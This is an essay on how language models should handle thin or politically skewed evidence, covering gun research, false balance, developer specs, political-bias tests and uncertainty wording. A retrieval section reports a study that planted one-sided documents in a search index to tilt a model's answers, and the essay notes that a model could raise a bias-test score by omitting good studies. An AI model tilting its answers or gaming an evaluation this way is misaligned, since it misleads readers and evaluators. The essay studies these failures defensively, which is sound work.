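Propagandists may not need to pay for research. Tobacco companies publicised independent studies that suited them, and *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates how well this could work. The simulated scientists test a new treatment that is slightly better than the old one and report all their results. Policymakers, who begin sceptical, hear from some of the scientists and also from a propagandist, who passes on only the results that favour the old treatment.

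In many runs, the scientists reached the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite, even though the propagandist used only real findings and nobody did bad science.

Small studies make it easier to mislead people by publishing selectively. If the new treatment succeeds 55% of the time and the old one 50%, about a quarter of studies with ten patients will have fewer than five successes and so favour the wrong treatment. With 1,000 patients, fewer than one study in a thousand will. Weatherall and colleagues found that a propagandist who runs their own studies should therefore make each one as small as possible, running more of them, and publish only the convenient ones.

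They also found that adding scientists can make the policymakers' beliefs worse. If each policymaker still listens to the same number of scientists, the extra research mainly gives the propagandist more misleading results to choose from. Tripling the number of gun studies could similarly mislead people who hear about them only from advocates. Both sides of the gun debate have plenty of results to choose from, and Murphy and Morral warn that low power can make even a significant result point the wrong way.

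In the main simulation, policymakers could count the same result twice, once from the scientist and again from the propagandist. The propagandist had less influence when they couldn't do this. The problem is extreme for a language model, because an advocacy group's favourite study may appear thousands of times in its training data, so the model needs to count each study once, however often it is mentioned.

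Simulations like these show that a body of evidence can be unrepresentative even when the researchers are honest and their papers are accurate. They don't measure how much any real field has gone wrong.

Accurate studies don't guarantee that anyone asked the right question. Tobacco companies spent heavily on research into other possible causes of cancer, such as diet and heredity. *Diversion Research* (Bramoullé, Figuières and Preti) puts the industry's funding at $355 million for more than 1,900 projects between 1954 and 1998. The research could be legitimate and still draw attention away from cigarettes. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) treats Coca-Cola's funding of research on exercise and obesity as a similar case. Exercise does affect health, so those studies needn't be wrong.

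O'Connor and Freeborn explain why even a perfectly rational reader can be misled. Someone who is sneezing might suspect a cold or pollen. Learning that the pollen count is high makes a cold less likely, because pollen already explains the sneezing. Similarly, each good study showing that inactivity causes obesity makes sugary drinks seem less important, unless someone is also funding studies of sugary drinks.

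### Where the starting probability comes from

When research is restricted, the evidence may barely change the starting probability, so a model has to choose that probability carefully. It can draw on evidence about similar laws, results from other countries, how the law is supposed to work, and how often comparable policies succeed.

Suppose nobody had yet studied red-flag laws. A model might begin with comparable policies. If eight out of twenty well-studied laws of roughly this kind had reduced deaths, that would suggest 40%. (The true rate might be lower, since researchers are more likely to publish successes.)

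The model could then consider how a red-flag law might reduce deaths. Most gun laws affect only new purchases, whereas a red-flag order removes guns that a person in crisis already has. But courts may issue too few orders to affect a whole state's death rate, and some people will find another gun or another method.

The most closely related evidence comes from waiting periods, which also put time between a suicidal person and a gun. RAND's reviewers found moderate evidence for them. Data from other countries can show whether suicides fall when guns become harder to get, but results from a country with few guns may not apply to Texas. Together, this evidence might raise the probability to 60%. The model must not count the waiting-period studies again as new evidence, because it has already used them to set the starting point.

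People can easily bring politics into these choices without noticing. A supporter of gun control might compare red-flag laws with safe-storage laws and start at 75%. A sceptic might compare them with the 1994 assault-weapons ban, whose effects were hard to detect, and start at 40%. Both would be citing real evidence. The experts RAND surveyed disagreed in a similar way, and a language model learns from text written by people on both sides.

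Using experts' numbers doesn't avoid the problem. Murphy and Morral warn that using a gun-control group's scorecard to predict deaths can be circular, because it mainly tests whether the group's expectations about each law were right. A model that took its starting probabilities from such a scorecard would start with the group's opinions.

A starting probability of 50% isn't automatically neutral either, because it depends on how the possibilities are worded. Giving "the law works" and "the law doesn't work" equal chances puts the probability that it works at 50%. But one could just as well divide the possibilities into "reduces deaths", "makes no real difference" and "increases deaths". If those get equal chances, the probability that the law works is 33%.

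Reasonable people can start with different probabilities, so it helps to repeat the calculation from several of them. The table shows the results for the evidence discussed above.

| Evidence | Bayes factor | Starting from 40% | Starting from 60% | Starting from 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence in an open field | 0.11 | 7% | 14% | 25% |
| Silence in a restricted field | 0.91 | 38% | 58% | 73% |
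| One null result, power 0.2 | 0.84 | 36% | 56% | 72% |
| One null result, power 0.8 | 0.21 | 12% | 24% | 39% |
| One published positive, power 0.5, a quarter of null results published | 4.6 | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| One positive, power 0.5, everything published | 10 | 87% | 94% | 97% |

When a restricted field publishes no studies, the sceptic and the supporter remain as far apart as they were, at 38% and 73%. An answer of "58%" would hide that most of the number came from the starting point. "Somewhere between about 40% and 75%, depending on which other laws you think are comparable" is more honest and shows what the disagreement is about. After a single published positive result, both are above 70%, so the choice of starting point matters much less.

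A model can also use a range to avoid the question. "Between 5% and 95%" is almost impossible to criticise and gives the reader no useful information. An informed person should be able to defend each end of the range with reasons, and the model should still give a single best estimate within it.

### "They blocked it, so it must be true"

People often treat the suppression of research as evidence for a claim the research might have supported. Under Bayes' rule, the strength of that evidence is given by the Bayes factor, which is the probability that someone would have blocked the research if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would have blocked it if the claim were false.

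A legislator who dislikes a whole line of research, or expects it to be biased, will probably block it whether or not the claim under study is true. The block then multiplies the odds of the claim by a factor close to 1, so a probability of 60% stays at about 60%.

A lack of evidence for a claim counts against it, if only weakly, even when someone might be hiding the evidence. In an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, who argued in 1942 that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was no comfort, because "we are just being lulled into a false sense of security". A secret network might well delay its sabotage, but the absence of sabotage was even more likely if there was no network, so it was evidence against one, however weak. Silence in the restricted field was likewise weak evidence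 that the law didn't work, because it had a chance of 0.90 if the law worked and 0.99 if it didn't.

Blocking research is evidence about the answer when the people who block it know something the public doesn't. Weatherall and colleagues note that the tobacco companies' own research had already linked smoking to health risks when they began their campaign to create doubt. At a National Academies workshop, a speaker named Michaels described internal papers showing that fossil fuel companies accurately understood the effects of continued emissions.

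Suppose a company with alarming internal results would obstruct outside research 80% of the time, and a company with reassuring results would do so 20% of the time. Obstruction is then evidence of harm with a Bayes factor of 4, and it raises a 60% probability of harm to 86%.

Withholding a finished study can be even more revealing. If a sponsor publishes 90% of its favourable results and 10% of its unfavourable ones, an unfavourable result is nine times as likely to go unpublished as a favourable one. This reasoning applies only when the sponsor has seen the result.

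Congress had no private knowledge in 1996 of whether red-flag laws work, because Connecticut didn't pass the first one until 1999. Gun-rights groups objected to research that was already public, so anyone can read those studies and judge them. Treating the objections as further evidence would count the same studies twice.

The NRA's leaders may have had a hunch that more research would go badly for them. A hunch is some evidence if the person has a good record of predicting such results, but it is much weaker evidence than internal test results. The same standard applies to psychologists who say their colleagues' hostility proves a taboo conclusion right, since those colleagues might be just as hostile to a false conclusion.

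Anyone who is sure of what the missing studies would have found can check whether that belief fits their current confidence. If they are 60% confident in a claim, the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing a new study, weighted by how likely each result is, must also average 60%. If they expect the study to raise their confidence on average, they should already be more confident, and they need a reason for that other than the study's absence.

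### Two claims at 60%

Two claims can have the same probability but rest on very different amounts of evidence. The economist Keynes, in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*, called the amount of relevant evidence behind a conclusion its "weight". New evidence can lower the probability, but in Keynes's view it always increases the weight. A model might go from 60% to 55% after reading ten good studies and have a much better basis for its answer. Keynes thought that people could compare the weights of two arguments only in some cases, so there is no general scale of weight to put beside the probability.

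The philosopher Skyrms (1977), in *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity*, proposed a related idea, now usually called resilience, which is how little a probability changes when new information comes in. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Credal resilience* illustrates it with coins. Someone with plenty of evidence that a coin is fair gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads, and will stay close to 50% after seeing four heads in a row. Someone who knows nothing about another coin might also start at 50%, but if they considered every possible bias equally likely, four heads in a row would move them to 83%.

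For questions about laws, resilience depends largely on what kind of study is possible. Suppose a model assigns 60% both to the claim that doctors can persuade suicidal patients to lock up their guns and to the claim that some law prevents mass shootings. Researchers could test the doctors' advice in an ordinary trial with a power of 0.9. A positive result would raise the probability to 96% and a null result would lower it to 14%, so the model should expect a large change either way.

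The next study of mass shootings might have power of only 0.1, because there are so few shootings to count. It would then have a 92% chance of giving a null result, which would lower the probability from 60% to 59%. Even a positive result would raise it only to 75%. The probability is resilient because the study would be weak, not because anyone knows much about the law. Resilience depends on the new evidence being considered, and a perfect study, if one were possible, would move the probability of each claim close to 0% or 100%.

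The cause of an evidence gap also affects how much new funding could change the probability. If the main obstacle is that nobody will pay for a feasible trial, the probability could change a great deal within a few years of the trial being funded, but if the main obstacle is a shortage of states or of events to count, more money may hardly change it. Effective Altruism Concepts points out that new information is usually worth more when resilience is low, because it is more likely to change the answer. On these numbers, a funder choosing between the two studies would learn far more from the trial of doctors' advice.

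## When to present both sides and when that misleads

After estimating a probability, a model still has to determine how much of its answer to give to the other side. Suppose it puts the probability that the measles vaccine doesn't cause autism at 97%, and the probability that some gun law reduces deaths at 60%. Giving "yes" and "no" a paragraph of equal length would badly mislead a parent asking about the vaccine, but would suit the gun law question fairly well.

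Treating the vaccine question as open is false balance, which means presenting two factual claims as equally supported when the evidence favours one. Treating the gun law as settled is overstated consensus, and it is just as much an error. The Brier score gives a way to compare them. The avoidable part of the score was (p − q)², where p is the stated probability. Here q can stand for the probability that the evidence justifies. If readers take equal treatment to mean 50% and a claim of consensus to mean 100%, the penalties are:

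| Probability the evidence justifies | Penalty for false balance (50%) | Penalty for overstated consensus (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 97% | 0.22 | 0.001 |

False balance is more harmful than overstated consensus above 75%, equally harmful at 75%, and less harmful below it. Many claims about gun laws probably belong below 75% or not far above it, so a model that avoids only false balance will quite often make the more harmful error.

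### What false balance does to readers

The best-known evidence on false balance comes from newspapers. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined a random sample of 636 articles on global warming from four leading US newspapers, published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it. Another 35% covered both views but emphasised the human contribution, which was closer to what climate scientists thought. These figures don't measure what readers believed afterwards.

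In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Dixon and Clarke randomly assigned 327 people to read news articles with claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, only claims against it, only claims for it, or unrelated information. People who read both sets of claims were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided. They seemed to be less certain because they believed experts were divided.

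Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, found that presenting both sides can mislead readers even when they are told how many experts are on each side. Every participant saw a complete count of how a panel of experts had divided on each issue, and some also read comments from two experts who disagreed. Those who read the comments distinguished less clearly between issues with a strong consensus and issues without one. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy.

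A chatbot could easily reproduce Koehler's experiment by accident. It might open with "nearly all studies find no link" and then give each side a paragraph, which could undo the opening sentence.

Statements about the weight of evidence seem to help somewhat. Kohl and colleagues (2016) found that telling readers how experts were divided among competing claims reduced some of the uncertainty they felt after seeing a lopsided dispute presented as a conflict. Imundo and Rapp reported a similar benefit for climate change in *When Fairness Is Flawed*. Koehler's counts were also a kind of weight-of-evidence statement, so the wording probably matters. It seems safest to state the weight of the evidence and give the weaker claim less space.

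The harm in these experiments came from making a lopsided question look close. RAND's survey found experts divided into two camps on red-flag laws, so the experiments give a model no reason to leave the doubters out of an answer about those laws.

### Claiming more agreement than there is

"Experts agree" is a factual claim, so a model that writes it should be able to identify the experts and the question they were asked. On gun policy, it often can't. RAND's top evidence grade, "supportive", describes what a handful of studies found, though it is easy to mistake for a consensus. The grade also applies to one effect at a time, so "supportive" evidence that child-access laws reduce injuries doesn't mean experts agree on those laws as a whole.

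Apparent agreement among researchers can also be weaker evidence than it looks, because they may share a flawed method or keep their doubts to themselves. But a model shouldn't assume that a consensus is fake just because these things are possible. On vaccines and autism, an answer can point to the large studies behind the consensus instead of appealing to authority.

### What developers tell their models

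The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, distinguishes factual questions from moral ones (OpenAI, 2025). The model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support when a question is factual. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally set out laws, social norms and differing views without taking a stance, though it should still say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Where there are several perspectives, it should give the strongest arguments for each and allocate attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

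The amount of space a view deserves can depend on whether we judge it by how widely it is accepted or by how much evidence supports it. For example, gun owners worry that storage laws cause deaths during break-ins, a concern that has barely been studied. It deserves a fair amount of space based on acceptance but almost none based on evidence. Leaving it out would penalise a view because little research had been done. A better answer would include the concern and say that it is almost untested.

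One of OpenAI's examples shows how balance on a moral question can hide factual ones. When asked whether taxes on the wealthy should rise, the model answers that higher taxes can raise significant revenue and that opponents think they could discourage investment. OpenAI marks this as a good answer, but it doesn't estimate the size of either effect. Economists have studied both, and omitting estimates leaves the reader to assume that the effects roughly cancel out.

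OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new edition of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new edition similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. A question on a political subject with thin evidence is one such case.

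Users and developers can change some of this behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI also promises never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. But another company could build an app on the same model and tell it to argue against affirmative action, and its users might not know.

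*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, generally prefers cultivating good judgement to relying on rules, partly because narrow rules can have broad side effects. For example, a model that learned always to recommend professional help with emotional topics, even when this wasn't in the person's interest, might come to care more about covering itself than about the person. A rule to always give both sides could plausibly go wrong in the same way.

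Under the constitution, Claude should also avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has, even if its view is in tension with official scientific or government bodies. This matters in politically constrained fields because official positions can change without new evidence. When the CDC revised its web page on vaccines and autism in November 2025, the Danish studies stayed the same, so a calibrated model's confidence should have barely moved. On political topics, Claude should offer balanced information and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

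President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, set two principles for the language models the US government buys. Under "truth-seeking", models must prioritise accuracy and scientific inquiry, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Under "ideological neutrality", models must be nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts for language models.

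Neither principle requires equal space for both sides, and the one on truth-seeking seems to weigh against it when the evidence is lopsided. But a company that fears losing a federal contract may decide that giving each side equal space is least likely to draw a complaint. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideological dogma and gives no example from the right, which could make companies more nervous about errors that favor the left than about errors that favor the right.

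### Two tests of even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, where each pair makes similar requests from opposing political positions. To invent an example, one prompt might ask for an essay arguing that red-flag laws save lives, and the other for an essay arguing that they don't. A second model grades whether the two responses are equally good, based partly on the quality of their evidence. It separately checks for refusals and for acknowledgment of opposing arguments. On even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. All three models date from 2025 or earlier.

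This test is good at catching a model that writes a full essay for one side and a few reluctant lines for the other. Its results are harder to interpret when one side has more studies. Suppose the essays argue over whether child-access laws prevent suicides among young people. In the "yes" essay, the model can cite several studies that met RAND's standards. In an honest "no" essay, it can point out that suicides without guns fell too, but it can't cite much else. A grader looking for equally good evidence would mark this pair down. The model could raise its score by leaving good studies out of the first essay or overselling weak ones in the second, but either would make it less accurate. The test works better if the grader asks whether the model searched equally hard for each side and judged all the studies by the same standard.

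OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach. The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, a reasoning model, graded the responses on five axes:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
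- covering one side selectively (asymmetric coverage)
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

Asymmetric coverage counts as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" and the user hasn't asked for one side. The first condition allows a model to answer the vaccine question plainly, but it also requires the grader to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, which is often the point in dispute. On a thinly studied question, a grader that treats a view as illegitimate because few studies support it would reward a model for ignoring the less-studied side.

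OpenAI found little bias on neutral prompts and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but most conversations aren't about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

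Neither test seems designed to detect when one side has more evidence because of what funders chose to pay for. Suppose there are twelve studies of a law's benefits and none of its harms, because nobody would fund research on harms. A model writes that research has found benefits and no evidence of harm. This answer reflects the balance of published studies, and a grader trained on the same literature may accept it. But readers will probably think that researchers looked for harm and didn't find any.

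Developers could fix this by instructing the grader to check whether the answer distinguishes between "researchers looked and found nothing" and "hardly anyone looked". The grader should also penalise the opposite mistake of assuming that the missing studies would have balanced the existing ones, since the lack of research on costs doesn't weaken the twelve studies of benefits.

### When the retrieved documents lean one way

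Many chatbots search for documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. OpenAI left web search out of its test, but search can make an answer one-sided even if the model has no slant of its own.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, measured this using 210 questions on 42 contested topics and a searchable collection of documents. They added documents that argued for only one side. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and found that the sources supported every verifiable claim. When the researchers added the most documents, the additions made up on average about 19% of the collection's pro-and-con documents on a topic.

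For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 read five documents and wrote a short answer. Another model labelled each answer +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral, and the researchers averaged the labels. Without added documents, the average was +0.04. When Claude read the top five search results, its answers leaned clearly in whichever direction the researchers had added documents.

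They tried two remedies. One was a quota, which replaced the top five results with two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral. The other was an instruction that warned the model that the documents might be unbalanced and told it to "weigh the strongest evidence on each side even-handedly". If the question was genuinely contested, the answer should reflect that. The table shows the average scores at the heaviest dose:

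| What the model received | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Top five search results | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Top five results and the instruction | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| Quota | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Quota and the instruction | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The instruction alone did little, presumably because a model can't weigh arguments it hasn't been given. Answers from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Moonshot models also leaned towards the added documents, and the quota and instruction together moved them all back towards zero.

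This is a useful defence against someone who floods a search index with true but selective material. But an average of zero may not be the right target for factual questions, because Yang and colleagues chose questions without a single widely accepted answer. If someone used their method on vaccines and autism, and 18 of the top 20 documents reported no link while two claimed one, the model would receive two of each, which would greatly overrepresent the documents claiming a link.

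The instruction can also create false balance, depending on how a model interprets it. Suppose five sound, independent studies test a law. Four find that it works and one finds that it doesn't, each with a Bayes factor of 3 in its own direction. Together they multiply the odds that the law works by 3⁴ ÷ 3 = 27, which raises a probability of 50% to 96%. A model that compares only the strongest study on each side gets 3 ÷ 3 = 1 and stays at 50%.

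But if the four favourable documents are all news reports of one study, it is correct to weigh one study against one, and 96% is far too high. The instruction therefore helps when one side has more documents because people repeated or planted them, and misleads when that side has more independent evidence. A model can distinguish these cases only by tracing the documents back to the studies behind them.

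The condition about "genuinely contested" questions should prevent false balance, but the quota undermines it, because almost every question will look contested if the model always receives two documents for and two against. Yang and colleagues also told the model to use only the retrieved documents and never to say that they were insufficient. When a question has little research behind it, the model therefore can't tell the reader that the evidence is insufficient, which may be the most important part of the answer.

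In a test of whether the method harmed ordinary answers, with no planted documents, it improved the coverage of arguments by about half a point on a five-point scale and hardly changed accuracy. However, the graders judged accuracy only against the documents supplied. An answer that correctly reported a two-to-two split among those documents would be marked accurate even if the full literature was split 18 to two.

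The quota also depends on labelling each document's stance correctly. In one case, two documents supported electronic voting machines by attacking online voting, and the software labelled both as opposed to the machines. The model received four supporting documents, one neutral document and no opposing ones, although the quota appeared to have been met.

For a factual question, it would make more sense to group the documents by study, discard the studies that fail a common standard, and tell the model how many remain on each side. It would still be worth searching for the less-studied side, since the top results may have missed it. If that search finds nothing, the model should report this instead of adding another opinion piece.

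### Three positions

Developers could tell a model to treat both sides equally on every question, to follow the weight of the evidence on every question, or to do the first on questions of value and the second on questions of fact. The table shows roughly what each policy would produce for three questions.

| Question | Equal treatment | Weight of evidence | Balance on values, evidence on facts |
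|---|---|---|---|
| Does the measles vaccine cause autism? | The case for and the case against | No, with very high confidence | No, with very high confidence |
| Do red-flag laws reduce firearm suicides? | The case for and the case against | Probably, on limited evidence | Probably, on limited evidence |
| Should a state pass a red-flag law? | The case for and the case against | Probably, if it saves lives | The likely effects, then how people with different values might weigh them |

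The argument for equal treatment is mostly about power. A few companies run models that a great many people consult, and their employees may share political leanings that affect which evidence looks strong to them. If the model always gives both cases, its makers can't favor one side. But equal treatment can make readers less sure of something true, as happened to Dixon and Clarke's readers. It also rewards anyone who can manufacture a second side, as tobacco companies did for decades.

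Authorities sometimes call a question settled when it isn't, and presenting both cases gives readers a chance to notice. But a model can describe a minority view fairly without implying that it has equal support. Equal treatment also still depends on the developer's judgement, because someone has to decide which views count as sides, and few people would want every geography answer to include the flat-earth view.

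Following the evidence on every question fits calibration best, because the answer then changes with the probability. The most serious worry is that politicians and funders affect which evidence exists. If a model repeats whatever the published studies favour, a legislature can influence its answers by cutting a research budget. A model can guard against this by weighing evidence rather than counting studies. If it allows for missing research, as the calculations in the previous section did, it will treat a lack of findings from an underfunded field as almost no evidence. This works for factual questions, but it doesn't help with whether a state should pass a red-flag law, because no study can determine how many prevented suicides would justify taking guns from someone who would never have used them to harm anyone.

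*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a LessWrong post about an early version of the spec, recommends separating empirical claims from value judgements and saying "if X is what you value then do Y" whenever possible. For example, a model could tell someone who cares most about preventing suicide that the evidence modestly favours a red-flag law, and tell someone who cares most about due process that the details of the court hearing matter more than the death rate.

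Critics can object that facts and values are hard to separate, since choosing to report gun deaths but not defensive gun use is a value judgement even if every number in the answer is correct. In a politically constrained field, funders have often already made that choice by paying for studies of some outcomes and not others. The model should therefore include the outcomes that matter to each side and say how strong the evidence on each one is, including when almost nobody has studied it. Deciding which outcomes are important enough to mention still takes judgement, but readers can see the list and object to it.

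With that addition, the split is the best of the three policies, but it is still easy to misuse. For example, a developer might classify gun control as a dispute about values and have the model give both sides equal space throughout, even though RAND's survey of experts showed that much of the argument is about facts. On those factual questions, a model should say which side the evidence favours and by how much, even when the difference is slight.

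## How to write the answer

A model's answer can mislead readers even when the probability behind it is well calibrated, because readers see only the words. If the model's estimate is 75% but readers come away believing 95%, the calibration hasn't helped them.

### The order of an answer

A good answer starts with what the person asked and leaves the background for later. The table shows the parts in order, for someone who asks whether their state should introduce a waiting period to prevent gun suicides. (The percentages in all the sample answers below are illustrative.)

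| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Best estimate and its direction | Waiting periods probably reduce gun suicides, perhaps by about a tenth. |
| How sure | I'd put the chance that they reduce them at all at about 85%. |
| What kind of studies | The evidence comes from comparing states that introduced waiting periods with states that didn't. |
| Why there are few, if that matters | (Left out here, because it wouldn't change the conclusion.) |
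| What would change the estimate | I'd be less confident if suicides without guns turned out to have fallen just as much. |
| Where values decide | Whether this justifies making someone who feels threatened wait for a gun depends on how you weigh the two. |

The estimate goes first because many people won't read much further. Opening with the Dickey Amendment would also encourage readers to see the rest as a story about politics.

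Saying what would change the estimate helps a sceptic look for the right study, though it is easy to leave out. A model that can't think of anything that would change its estimate is probably overconfident. The sentence about values belongs only where the question calls for it, so an answer about whether waiting periods reduce suicides wouldn't need one.

A two-sentence answer should still include the estimate, the confidence and the strength of the evidence: "Waiting periods probably reduce gun suicides (about 85% likely). The evidence is good by the standards of gun research, but it comes from comparing states, so the size of the effect is uncertain."

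There are two exceptions. When hardly anyone has studied the question, the second sentence should be about the lack of research. When the person asks what a state should do, the second sentence has to mention the value judgement, or the answer will look like a recommendation.

### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, needs large teams of scientists to describe uncertainty in the same way. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out one scale for confidence and another for likelihood.

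Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level by looking at how strong the evidence is and how far it agrees. The result is not a probability. Likelihood is a probability, and each term has a fixed range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
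| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

IPCC authors may not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. We can be very confident that a fair coin is about as likely as not to land heads. If nobody had studied a law, they would report "limited evidence" and "low agreement" instead. A chatbot that answers "it's about 50/50" because it found no studies makes the mistake this rule is meant to prevent.

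When the direction of an effect is clear but its size isn't, writers should give their confidence in the direction and explain how far they can rule out the opposite. Where the evidence is overwhelming, they can drop the qualifiers and state a fact. For example, the answer to whether the measles vaccine causes autism is "no" rather than "very unlikely".

An AI model shouldn't copy the IPCC in everything, though. Mastrandrea and colleagues generally reserve likelihoods for findings that authors hold with high or very high confidence. A model that followed this rule strictly would give no probability for red-flag laws. The rule is reasonable, because a number can look more solid than the studies behind it. But if the answer gives no number, people who have to vote on a law will supply their own, which will probably suit their politics. Nobody can score an answer without a probability, either.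 It seems better to give the number and say in the next sentence how weak the evidence is.

Ordinary words also seem better for this than labels such as "medium confidence". *Confident, likely, or both?*, an article on how IPCC authors use the scales, mentions criticism that they applied them inconsistently and that the distinctions remain unclear. A chatbot's readers, who have never seen the guidance note, would have even more trouble with them.

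### Why words need numbers

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how the public in 24 countries, using 17 languages, understands the IPCC's terms for probability. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por et al.) describes the study, in which participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. According to Budescu (2016), *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, the study received almost 11,000 valid responses, and in every sample people's estimates were much closer to 50% than the IPCC had intended.

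One of the sentences described more frequent heatwaves as "very likely", which the IPCC defines as at least 90%. The vast majority of participants took it to mean around 70%, according to Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university. They had the IPCC's table of definitions available, so a developer can't solve the problem by publishing a glossary.

Printing the range next to the word worked much better. For the most extreme terms, it doubled the share of people whose interpretation matched the IPCC's. Budescu's team also tried redefining the terms to fit everyday usage, which raised the share of matching interpretations from 26% to around 40%, though most still didn't match.

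This pull towards the middle distorts well-supported claims the most. If the evidence justifies 97% and the reader comes away with 70%, the gap adds about 0.07 to the reader's expected Brier score, even though the model was right. A reader could also end up about equally sure that vaccines don't cause autism and that red-flag laws prevent suicides.

Models' own hedges aren't reliable either. The hedges that Liu and Cohan tested shifted in meaning between tasks. They also tended to express similar levels of confidence, so a model's choice of phrase often revealed little about how sure it was. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues used political statements that PolitiFact had fact-checked. When a model was unsure about a statement, its explanation sounded considerably surer than it was.

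A model should normally give both a word and a number, as in "probably (about 75%)". The word makes the sentence easy to read, and the number specifies what the word means. The model should round the number, because a handful of studies is too little evidence to distinguish 73% from 75%.

### Ranges and trust

Some experts worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

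In the first experiment, participants read an estimate of UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only the estimate, a second also saw a range, and a third also saw a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.5 for the estimate alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. Van der Bles and colleagues pooled four of the experiments and found that ranges reduced trust slightly and verbal statements reduced it considerably more.

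In an experiment on unemployment figures, trust fell when people saw only a range, but didn't fall significantly when they also saw a central estimate. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't make the figure seem less certain. A model should therefore give both an estimate and a range, as in "about 75%, and anything from 60% to 90% is defensible", and shouldn't rely on the word "estimated" to convey uncertainty.

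Another experiment used migration figures, which are politically contested in Britain. People who disliked immigration already trusted the numbers less, but seeing the uncertainty affected their trust no differently from anyone else's. In the last experiment, on the BBC News website, giving a range around the unemployment rate didn't reduce readers' trust.

These results are encouraging, but the numbers were official statistics with a measured margin of error. A range for the probability that a law works is a judgement, and people may be less forgiving when a chatbot makes it. Participants also barely reacted to how wide a range was when they had nothing to compare it with, so a wide range should be described as wide in the answer.

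### Longer answers sound surer

People often can't tell when an AI model is unsure. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Participants could see the model's explanation but not its internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. The study used three models, all from 2024 or earlier.

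Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they were more confident in the right answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75–78% of the time.

In the experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes. A six-part answer could have the same effect. However, the explanations tested mostly argued for the model's answer, and a paragraph about the weaknesses of the studies might affect readers differently. The finding is still a good reason to cut any part that the reader doesn't need.

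When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the explanation's wording ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") matched the model's internal confidence, people's judgements of the model's accuracy were much closer to its real accuracy. Their own answers to the questions didn't improve, however, because they could tell that the model was probably wrong but didn't know the right answer.

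Hedges are useful only if the model leaves them out when its confidence is high. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedges made people accept fewer of an AI's answers without improving accuracy.

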